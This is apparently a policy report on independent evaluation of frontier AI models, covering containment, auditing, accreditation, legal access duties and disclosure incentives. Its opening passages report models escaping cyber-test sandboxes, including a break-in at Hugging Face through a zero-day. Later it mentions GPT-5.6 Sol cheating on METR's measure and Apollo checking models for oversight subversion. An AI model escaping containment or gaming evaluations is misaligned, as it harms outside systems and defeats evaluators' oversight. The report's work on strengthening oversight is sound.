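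More than one party can contribute to such a failure. Whoever configures the environment, whether an outside evaluator or the developer, has to block routes to real systems and check that they are blocked before the test begins. The developer supplies the model and usually knows most about its hacking skills, so it has reason to monitor the runs too. Anthropic did not notice the incidents at first, so monitoring failed as well as containment. A competent evaluator using a valid test could still have made the containment mistake, because it concerns the setup of a particular run.

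A leak can also stop a score from measuring what the evaluator intended, because a model that was supposed to attack a simulated company may find solutions online or spend its time on the wrong target.

Afterwards, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations, and Cotra notes that it also reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Stopping the tests prevented further leaks of this kind but also reduced outside scrutiny of a skill that had just proved dangerous.

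The break-in at Hugging Face had a different cause. OpenAI's models escaped through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's makers did not yet know about. A routine check can detect an open internet connection but not an undiscovered flaw. To guard against such flaws, an evaluator needs several layers of containment and someone monitoring the traffic.

None of SecureBio's five headings for AEF-1 covers containment, and the network's guidance refers evaluators elsewhere for advice on how to configure sandboxes. SoftwareSeni recommends that customers ask for monitoring logs, details of the sandbox and a record of which safeguards the evaluator switched off. A standard could require evaluators to keep these records for every test of hacking skills, although they might have to withhold some details from the public.

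### Testing competence and validating methods

Forensic laboratories take proficiency tests, in which analysts examine samples whose correct results the organisers already know. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar tests for AI evaluators and suggest hiding some among ordinary work, since people may be more careful when they know they are being tested. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 already sets requirements for organisations that run proficiency tests.

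For AI, the organisers might train a hidden ability into a model and see whether evaluators find it. They would need several such models to distinguish skill from luck. An evaluator who finds half of all hidden abilities has a one-in-eight chance of finding three out of three, but only about a 2% chance of finding six out of six.

Kalkar and colleagues also propose a professional certificate that evaluators would renew periodically, with specialised versions for particular fields. Certified evaluators could still use an invalid method, so separate research bodies would study what each method can show. In nuclear safety, for example, regulators compare a computer model's predictions with experimental data. AI evaluators could compare their predictions with how models behave after release, but this works only for harms common enough to count, so it could not validate a test for catastrophic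 loss of control.

### Inspecting and repeating finished work

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects selected audits by the firms it supervises. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body do the same with AI evaluations. It would inspect some at random, along with those that have serious consequences or have drawn credible complaints. Inspectors could accept the work, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the evaluator would have to reanalyse the data or test again at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would receive no new assignments while the body reviewed its status.

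Suppose an evaluator completes 20 assessments a year and four are deficient. Inspectors who examine three at random have about a 51% chance of finding at least one of the four. If they examine eight, the chance rises to about 90%. Because most AI evaluators complete few assessments, inspectors could cover a large share of each evaluator's work.

Random samples are much less useful for finding rare faults within an assessment. If Anthropic's three incidents occurred in one run each, an inspector who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them, and would have had to read about 89,000 for a 95% chance. Checking the environments' configuration would probably have been faster.

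Repeating an evaluation can reveal errors that do not appear in the evaluator's records. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a panel of other evaluators review disputed findings. They also propose that the original evaluator retest a model after the developer fixes a problem, to check that the fix worked and caused no new faults. If a second team repeats an evaluation, it should use a different method where possible, so that it does not repeat the first team's mistakes.

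To make both kinds of check easier, evaluators would register a plan before testing that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. They would document later changes and report exploratory findings separately. An inspector could then see whether an evaluator had changed the question after seeing the results.

### Reporting that the evidence is insufficient

An evaluator who can only pass or fail a model has to guess when the evidence is too weak to support either verdict. Kalkar and colleagues propose that reports list separately what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess because information was missing. They would also require evaluators to say when no reliable method exists for answering a question.

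Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research will assess four claims, according to thezvi: that training did not encourage OpenAI's models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that the models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has promised to state which questions it could not assess. Because the claims are public beforehand, readers can tell if the reports fail to address one.

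An evaluator that wants to keep a client could also abuse the option of calling the evidence insufficient, using it to avoid criticising a model. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to record what information they asked for, why they asked for it, and how not having it affected the assessment. An inspector could use these records to tell a real obstacle from an excuse.

### The risk of accrediting too early

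Accreditation would combine many of these checks. An outside body would decide which organisations are qualified, review them periodically and withdraw its approval from those that did poor work. Some US states have begun to create such schemes by law. The main objection is that nobody yet knows which methods deserve approval. In an early statement of its approach, the UK's AISI said the science was too new for evaluations to certify that a system was safe. Cotra's doubts about verifying safety support this objection.

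If an accreditor approved particular methods now, evaluators might keep using them after they stopped working, because switching to a new method could put their accreditation at risk. For example, a rule written in 2025 might have required evaluators to report METR's time horizon as a single number, but GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would have made any single number misleading. Developers could also train their models to do well on the approved tests. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting standards could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

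Accreditation could also favour large firms because much of its cost is fixed. If the paperwork and staff cost $300,000 a year, a group with a budget of $1 million would spend 30% of it on compliance, compared with 0.3% for a firm with $100 million. A small group of biologists may know far more about the risk in question than a large consultancy that already has compliance departments. If such groups left the field, accreditation could lower the quality of evaluations.

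Kalkar and colleagues propose reducing these risks by introducing the requirements in stages. At first, an accreditor would check only expertise and quality management. It would require validated methods once they existed. A small organisation could show good management with detailed protocols and declarations of conflicts, without a separate compliance team. Accreditation would cover only defined kinds of work, so a specialist in AI tutors could not use that accreditation to assess hacking skills. Small groups could work together under one organisation that remained accountable for the result.

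A staged scheme could still mislead people if they took "accredited evaluator" to mean that the evaluator's tests could establish a model's safety. But waiting for mature methods would leave developers to decide which organisations are competent, when outsiders cannot easily judge those organisations' work. An accreditor could begin with requirements that do not depend on settled science, such as declaring conflicts of interest, keeping complete records and sealing off a test environment before running a model in it.

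## Access duties in law and in voluntary codes

Accreditation does not give an evaluator the right to see anything that a developer wants to keep private. Access depends on the developer having a legal duty to open its models or records, or at least having promised to do so. By late 2026 the European Union, several US states and the White House had produced such duties and promises. The table compares them and adds Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has the most fully developed procedure for access to company data, although the Act covers social media and search engines, not AI models as such.

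| Instrument and status | Who must open what | To whom | Who chooses the evaluator | What becomes public | On refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models: the model, if necessary with source code | The European Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission | No duty to publish results | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
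| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, July 2025) | Signatories: the model, information and time | Qualified independent evaluators | The developer | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | No fine under the Code itself |
| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers: published safety frameworks, but no access for evaluators | The public and state authorities | The developer, if it uses one | The framework, with redactions | Fines for failing to publish |
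| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026, audits from 2028) | Large developers: materials needed for the audit | An independent auditor | The developer | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for having no proper audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026), Connecticut HB 5222 (passed May 2026) | Nothing, unless a company volunteers | State-approved or registered evaluators | The state approves evaluators, and the company decides whether to use one | Under SB 813, evaluators' methods and funding changes | No penalty for declining |
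| FRONTIER Act (bill in the US House) | Large developers: materials, records, staff and systems | An auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed evaluator | The developer | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million a day |
| White House accord (voluntary, September 2026) | What each company agrees to show | External auditors | OpenAI chose its own | Depends on the contract | No legal penalty |
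| Digital Services Act, Article 40 (in force) | Very large platforms: internal data on systemic risks | Vetted researchers | Researchers apply and a regulator vets them | Research results, free of charge | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint outside experts and can demand access through an API or other technical means. An organisation such as METR could examine a model without the developer's invitation, but only if the Commission appointed it. The power suits investigations of particular models better than routine testing before every release, and Article 92 doesn't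 require the Commission to publish its findings.

The Code of Practice governs routine outside testing. Appendix 3.5, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The Code does not specify what access counts as "appropriate".

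A signatory may skip external evaluation if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model that has already passed a full risk assessment. The developer has to show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and that no known difference in its design or safeguards would increase the risk. The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, and it would rarely cover a new flagship, which normally outperforms its predecessor. However, the developer makes the comparison itself, and simple benchmarks may miss a change in behaviour that outside testers would have looked for.

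The Code also excuses a signatory that searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. It gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The developer must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. Some exception is hard to avoid because so few evaluators are available. But a developer's own terms affect whether anyone takes the job, as when Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 at short notice. If a developer could treat such a refusal as a shortage of evaluators, it could escape the duty by offering too little time.

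Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its chain of thought where available. They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Developers select the evaluators using criteria they publish themselves, and the Code requires only an "adequate" number.

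The same measure contains a safe harbor, in which signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing results, if the evaluators respect limits on matters such as user data and public safety. Developers normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. This favors evaluators more than many private agreements do, since those let a developer block confidential findings indefinitely.

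The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the AI Act, but not for breaking the Code alone. A developer that breaks the Code loses a recognised way of showing that it complies with the Act. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements, but it has not promised to meet them in the way Appendix 3.5 describes.

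### From published frameworks to audits

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. SB 53 also requires developers to report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this reliance on developers' own documents with the independent verification that Illinois has introduced. DLA Piper (2026), also a law firm, considers the three state laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits.

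The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Because the state doesn't license or assign auditors, a developer can still look for a lenient one, as long as the auditor has demonstrated competence.

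The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, reports and truthful statements, and assesses its internal controls. This is different from judging whether a model is safe. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act doesn't require it to use them for every model. OpenAI's existing policy, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is to work with third parties "when available and feasible", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind use external evaluations "as appropriate". An auditor could find that a company had followed such a policy even if no outsider had tested its latest model.

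The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The Act does not expressly mention staff interviews or access to live systems, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that the general wording covers it. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may ban copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises.

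The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. The state agency and the attorney general receive the redacted version too. Unlike the evaluators in Anthropic's top tier, an Illinois auditor has no express right to challenge a redaction publicly, and the Act provides no procedure for officials to overrule one.

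The Act is weakest where a developer refuses an auditor access to information. Its list of punishable violations includes failing to have the required audit, but not refusing the auditor a particular document. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary access is not the audit the Act requires. If a court disagreed, the auditor could still disclose the gap, since the report has to describe the information reviewed. Even if the attorney general won, the fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just meets the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

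According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin. The Act sets no deadline for completing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well after January 2028.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that some commentators call the FRONTIER AI Act, would go further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced, not enacted.

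The bill would require two kinds of outside review. Large developers would have to hire a third party every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. A developer counts as large if, over 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Very large developers, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The Department of Commerce would license these organisations. A developer could therefore fail an IVO's review even if it had followed its own framework.

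A model meets the standard of adequacy if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass despite a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Regulations under the bill could set more demanding minimum requirements for assessments. Without them, IVOs would have to estimate economic benefits as well as dangers, and current safety evaluators have little experience doing that.

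IVOs would have clearer access rights than auditors in Illinois. On request, a developer would have to give them timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. It could impose only security rules that were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The IVO would describe any material restriction in its report and send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the text before officials read it. The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months.

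Developers would publish redacted reports within 30 days. If federal officials or participating state attorneys general thought a redaction too broad, the Commerce official responsible for AI security would have 30 days to review it, and could read the unredacted text in private. The bill does not let the IVO start this review. The same official could order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, but would happen only at the official's discretion.

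An IVO that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic that would likewise reserve government action for imminent catastrophic risks. They object that this leaves out more common harms.

Refusing access would be a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million a day, so a very large developer that withheld records for 90 days could owe $90 million. In Illinois, the maximum for a first violation would be $1 million however long the refusal lasted, unless a court counted it as several violations. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, but it covers refusals of access to the Commission, not to an evaluator the company has invited.

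Very large developers would still choose their IVO, so they could still look for a lenient one. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, which gives it a reason to be strict. But the bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so victims could not sue an IVO that had merely been careless. Without this protection, small evaluators might refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them.

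The duty to hire an IVO would begin only after the department had licensed one able to take on work, and developers would then have up to a year. Like the Code's exception for a failed search, this makes the duty depend on the supply of evaluators. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in the Great American AI Act, a wider draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June. The FRONTIER Act supplies legislative text for one part of that draft.

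### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, while the bill was in committee, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A signatory that breaks the agreement faces no legal penalty, though it may suffer politically.

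OpenAI's four agreements of November are an example of what such a promise can produce. They provide real access and some publication rights, but OpenAI negotiated the scope separately with each evaluator. Another signatory could choose different evaluators, show them less and still describe the result as an independent assessment. Companies may give access sooner under the accord than a law would have required, since Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, but evaluators cannot go to court if that access falls short.

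### Approved evaluators whom nobody has to hire

California has taken a third approach, in which the state approves evaluators but developers don't have to use them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law as signed on 9 September. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency has to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Applicants will submit their methods and show that they have expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. Those companies may pay them at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

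SB 813 states that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, release or operate an AI system in California. It also gives designated IVOs no right of access. IVOs report to the state every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their governance or funding, but not on what they found at particular developers. AB 1405, which the governor signed alongside SB 813, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Auditors have to register by 2029. Customers can use the register to see which auditors are in the market, but registration does not oblige developers to hire one.

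Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Participation is voluntary, and Kalkar and colleagues report that a verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A bill introduced in Ohio would also create voluntary licences, and Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful there.

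There are good reasons to start with designation and no universal duty. SB 813 applies to AI systems in general, so a universal duty would burden start-ups whose products pose little risk. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may need independent verification. A mandate introduced before there are enough competent evaluators could also lead to hurried audits done mainly to satisfy the law. Designation lets the state learn which methods work and withdraw approval from poor evaluators before anyone has to rely on them. Legislators can add a duty later, when evaluators will already have experience.

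Developers may also have incentives to commission audits without being compelled to. Under SB 813, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Insurers and large customers might also ask for one. But the value of that evidence may be modest. If a company has a 2% chance each year of losing a case that would cost it $100 million, its expected annual loss is $2 million. An audit that halved the chance would reduce that loss by $1 million, so the company would benefit from buying one for $300,000 but not a thorough one for $2 million. Unless courts and insurers distinguish thorough audits from less thorough ones, this incentive favours the cheapest audit that meets the standard.

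The main objection is that the developers with most to hide can decline to take part. Companies that expect a poor assessment have reason not to commission one, because it could become evidence against them. Companies that do take part keep their bargaining power, because an IVO that demands internal records can lose the work to one that does not. Kalkar and colleagues quote a study by Smith, McKenzie and Jones, which describes a review limited to what the developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". State approval could make such a review more persuasive without making it more thorough.

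Voluntary designation may not create many evaluators. An organisation has to pay for security, staff and an application before it earns anything, and it cannot know how many developers will hire it. A legal duty would make demand more predictable. Public opinion also seems to favour mandatory rules. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. But such a general question is little guide to which companies a law should cover or what it should make them disclose.

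The case for waiting is strongest for small developers and low-risk products, and weakest for the few companies building the most capable models, which can afford thorough audits and have already hosted outside evaluators. The laws of Illinois and California would complement each other, because Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors, while California will approve evaluators but requires no audits. A developer could use a California-designated IVO for its Illinois audit if the IVO met the Illinois conditions, but neither law requires the developer to do so.

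### How the Digital Services Act settles disputes over data

Most of these instruments grant access in general terms and leave developers and evaluators to argue about particular documents. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act sets out what happens in such an argument. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and works as follows:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator. Applicants have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.
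2. They also have to explain why they need the data and the time requested. Under Article 40(8)(e), both must be "necessary for, and proportionate to, the purposes" of research on systemic risks.
3. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to object. It may argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose another way to provide access, or other data that would serve the same purpose.
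5. The regulator decides on the objection within another 15 days.
6. The researcher examines the data under suitable protections. For sensitive material these can include a "data vault", a controlled environment that restricts copying. The researcher has to publish the results free of charge.

A platform therefore cannot settle an access request just by declaring data confidential. It has to offer an alternative, and someone else decides whether that alternative is good enough. Researchers owe the public something in return for access, as rating agencies do under Rule 17g-5, but the researchers' duty is to publish, and it applies to each project and has no quota.

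Access to internal data under this procedure began only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Researchers have had longer to use a simpler right in the same article, which lets them collect data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome for researchers. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. These cases show that large companies may resist giving access even to public data, and that a regulator can eventually make resistance expensive. They are not evidence that the procedure for internal data produces good research.

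An AI evaluator would also need a faster objection process. The two 15-day periods for an objection could add 30 days, which is longer than any disclosed pre-release testing period. The delay would matter less for a standing team or an annual audit, where the evaluator can continue with other work while a dispute is pending.

Kalkar and colleagues propose adapting the procedure for IVOs. An oversight body would check that the evaluator's requests for information were proportionate. A company that objected would have to suggest an alternative, and an independent arbitration authority would make a binding decision.

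Even a clear right to information can fail if the organisation under review doesn't control that information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an algorithm that an outside company had developed. The agency depended on that company to retrieve the data and could not supply complete and credible records on time, which delayed later audits. A hospital or bank that uses an AI model faces a similar problem because the developer keeps most of the records about how the model works. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want laws to require developers to share such information with IVOs that assess their customers' systems. The AI Act already requires developers to give some technical information to companies that build on their models, while protecting trade secrets, but that duty doesn't extend to outside evaluators.

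## Effects on the number and the quality of evaluations

Lawmakers expect that requiring developers to give evaluators access will produce more and better evaluations, but most of these requirements are too new to have done either. Researchers' counts come almost entirely from years when developers could choose whether to admit outside evaluators and what to publish. These counts provide a baseline for judging the new laws and show what developers do when disclosure is voluntary.

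### Outside testers in recent model reports

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers and records who tested each one's flagship model before release, based on public documents and a survey up to June 2026. Four of the nine named outside testers.

| Developer and model | Outside organisations named | Longest access for any of them | Grade for risk assessment |
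|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | Not stated | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Between 2 and 3 weeks | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | Between 2 and 3 weeks | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 | Not stated | D+ |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None commissioned | – | F |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | – | D- |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | None named | – | F |

The OpenAI figure excludes individual testers and METR, which did not test GPT-5.5 directly. The table lists 17 engagements by 12 organisations in total. Apollo Research tested three of the four models, so a mistake in its methods could affect most of the industry's leading developers at once.

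The number of testers is a poor guide to quality. Meta named eight organisations and Anthropic named one, but Anthropic received the better grade. The grade also covers a developer's internal tests. Some of the eight organisations helped Meta design and interpret its own biosecurity tests, which is closer to contract work than to an independent check.

The Future of Life Institute also looked for independent reviews of the developers' own safety evaluations and found no mention of one for any of the nine models. This count excludes METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports because they covered earlier models. Counts also don't reflect the depth of evaluators' access. METR lists fewer model evaluations for 2026 than for 2025, although its access became much deeper in 2026.

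### Who reports on social impact

The largest count covers evaluations of AI's social impacts. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers had issued with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Annotators scored each report on each subject from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand and interpret the result).

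Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations 2.64. In a statistical model that adjusted for factors such as the year and the type of organisation, the odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times lower for developers, depending on the subject. The data on working conditions were too sparse for a reliable estimate.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected sources. They counted a developer's report even if it said nothing about bias, but they found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of bias and the other subjects. If three of ten developers evaluated bias in full detail and the other seven said nothing, the average would be 0.9, even though every existing evaluation would score 3. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from third parties, and reviewers tend to insist on detail. The scores measure how fully an organisation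 reported its work and don't show whether the work was sound.

The comparison over time avoids the first of these problems because it compares developers' reports with each other. For environmental costs, the average fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on other subjects changed less steadily, and reporting on bias recovered somewhat in that last quarter. Meta had published strong bias evaluations for its early Llama models but mentioned such evaluations only vaguely for its most recent one.

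Third-party evaluators cannot fill every gap in developers' reporting. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Outsiders had published almost nothing on these conditions either, because they cannot study them unless developers reveal whom they employ and where. More independent evaluators would not help unless they had a right to the data.

Reuel and colleagues left out joint work with METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI because it dealt with other risks, such as biosecurity. Their figures therefore do not show whether third parties also report in more detail on dangerous capabilities.

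### Who controls the tests

Counting participants can overstate how many organisations could carry out an evaluation on their own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs, and applies this distinction to 12 evaluation projects in Africa between 2022 and 2025.

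African researchers led the design of eight projects but had a high degree of independence in only two, where they also controlled the resources. Where they controlled only the design, their independence was at most partial. For example, the teams behind three language benchmarks relied on credits from technology companies or other short-term sources, and might not have been able to renew them when new models appeared. The link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, because the study counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The study describes the link as a documented pattern, not a statistical result.

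A lack of money did not always prevent evaluations. One of the two most independent projects had no outside funding and ran on a university's hardware, plus some rented computing. In another study, a team in Barcelona designed an evaluation and ran it on a single consumer graphics card, using ultrasound scans supplied by hospitals in five African countries.

Adan and colleagues found a similar division of labour among the ten members of the international network of government institutes in three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but nothing in the published reports indicates that it ran a model in any of the three tests. Nothing indicates that Canada's institute did either, so national income does not fully explain the pattern. The reports do not show whether either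 country wanted to run models.

The division of work may have affected quality. In the third test, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had the Kiswahili speakers who could best have noticed the errors, but the lead institutes controlled the scoring. In a count of participating countries, Kenya would count as much as Singapore, which led the test with the UK.

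### Testing time since April 2025

In April 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. The testing periods disclosed since then show no steady trend. METR had more time with OpenAI's models later that year than with GPT-4.5 in February, but SecureBio had less time with Astra in 2026 than with GPT-5.5.

However, each evaluator's series has only two or three data points. Evaluators also needed different amounts of time, because METR measures long autonomous tasks and SecureBio mainly tests knowledge of biology.

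OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access anyone had to GPT-5.5 was between two and three weeks. That figure is accurate but can mislead on its own, since SecureBio had only 8 days. Both periods are shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. Nobody has published a complete series of access periods for any developer, so it is impossible to say whether the average evaluator now has more or less time than in early 2025.

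### Why silence should unravel

Economists have an argument for why developers might disclose their results even if no law requires it. Suppose three developers deserve safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Each knows its own score, and readers know the three scores but not which developer has which. If all three stay silent, readers assume each has the average score, 60.

The best developer can then gain 30 points by proving that it deserves 90, so it discloses. Readers now know that the remaining two average 45. The middle developer deserves 60 and can gain 15 points, so it discloses too. Only the worst developer is left, and readers can infer its score of 30 from its silence. With more developers, the same thing happens in more steps, because any silent developer that deserves more than the silent group's average has a reason to disclose.

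If this worked perfectly, mandatory disclosure would add nothing. But it can stop early for several reasons.

- **Disclosure is costly.** Suppose that preparing an evaluation for publication, or revealing trade secrets in it, costs a developer as much as losing 20 points. The best developer still discloses, because it gains 30. The middle one would gain only 15, so it stays silent, and readers continue to give both silent developers 45. The worst developer keeps 15 points that it does not deserve.
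- **Disclosure creates legal risk.** A record of known faults can help someone suing the developer. This cost is usually higher for developers with worse records, so it discourages disclosure where the public would benefit from it most.
- **Readers don't penalise silence.** If readers go on assuming 60 for any silent developer, the middle one gains nothing by disclosing and the worst one gains 30 points by keeping quiet.
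- **A developer may have nothing to disclose.** Readers often cannot distinguish a developer that never ran a test from one that ran it and hid the result. A developer that expects a bad result then has a reason not to test at all, so voluntary disclosure could reduce the number of evaluations.

The argument also assumes that developers cannot lie, or that someone would catch them if they did. Without outside checks, the worst developer could claim a score of 90.

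Interviews with developers support some of these explanations. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked on building, evaluating or governing models. One said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they do not want to look bad, which suggests that they expect truthful reporting to harm them more than not reporting. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are.

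### Testing the theory on the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index allows a rough test, because part of its evidence comes from a voluntary survey. For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute sent companies 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblower protection, outside testing and models used internally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025).

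Answering the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) does not commit a company to much. The institute let companies skip questions and told them it planned to publish all responses in full. When asked who had tested its model, Anthropic referred the institute to its system cards and website.

Expert reviewers receive the evidence and grade each company in six domains, giving each indicator whatever weight they think it deserves, so a missing answer carries no fixed deduction. Taking part in the survey is one of ten indicators in one domain. If reviewers weighted all indicators in that domain equally, refusing to answer would lower a company's overall grade by at most about 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. The larger effect on the grade comes from reviewers having no evidence of good practices that the company has not published.

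| Company | Answered in 2026 | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not rated | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | Not rated | 0.33 |

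The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In 2026 the five companies that answered took the top five places, averaging 1.83 compared with 0.58 for the rest. This fits the theory that better companies disclose, but it would also happen if reviewers gave lower grades to companies they knew less about. In either case unravelling was incomplete, since complete unravelling would have left only the worst company silent.

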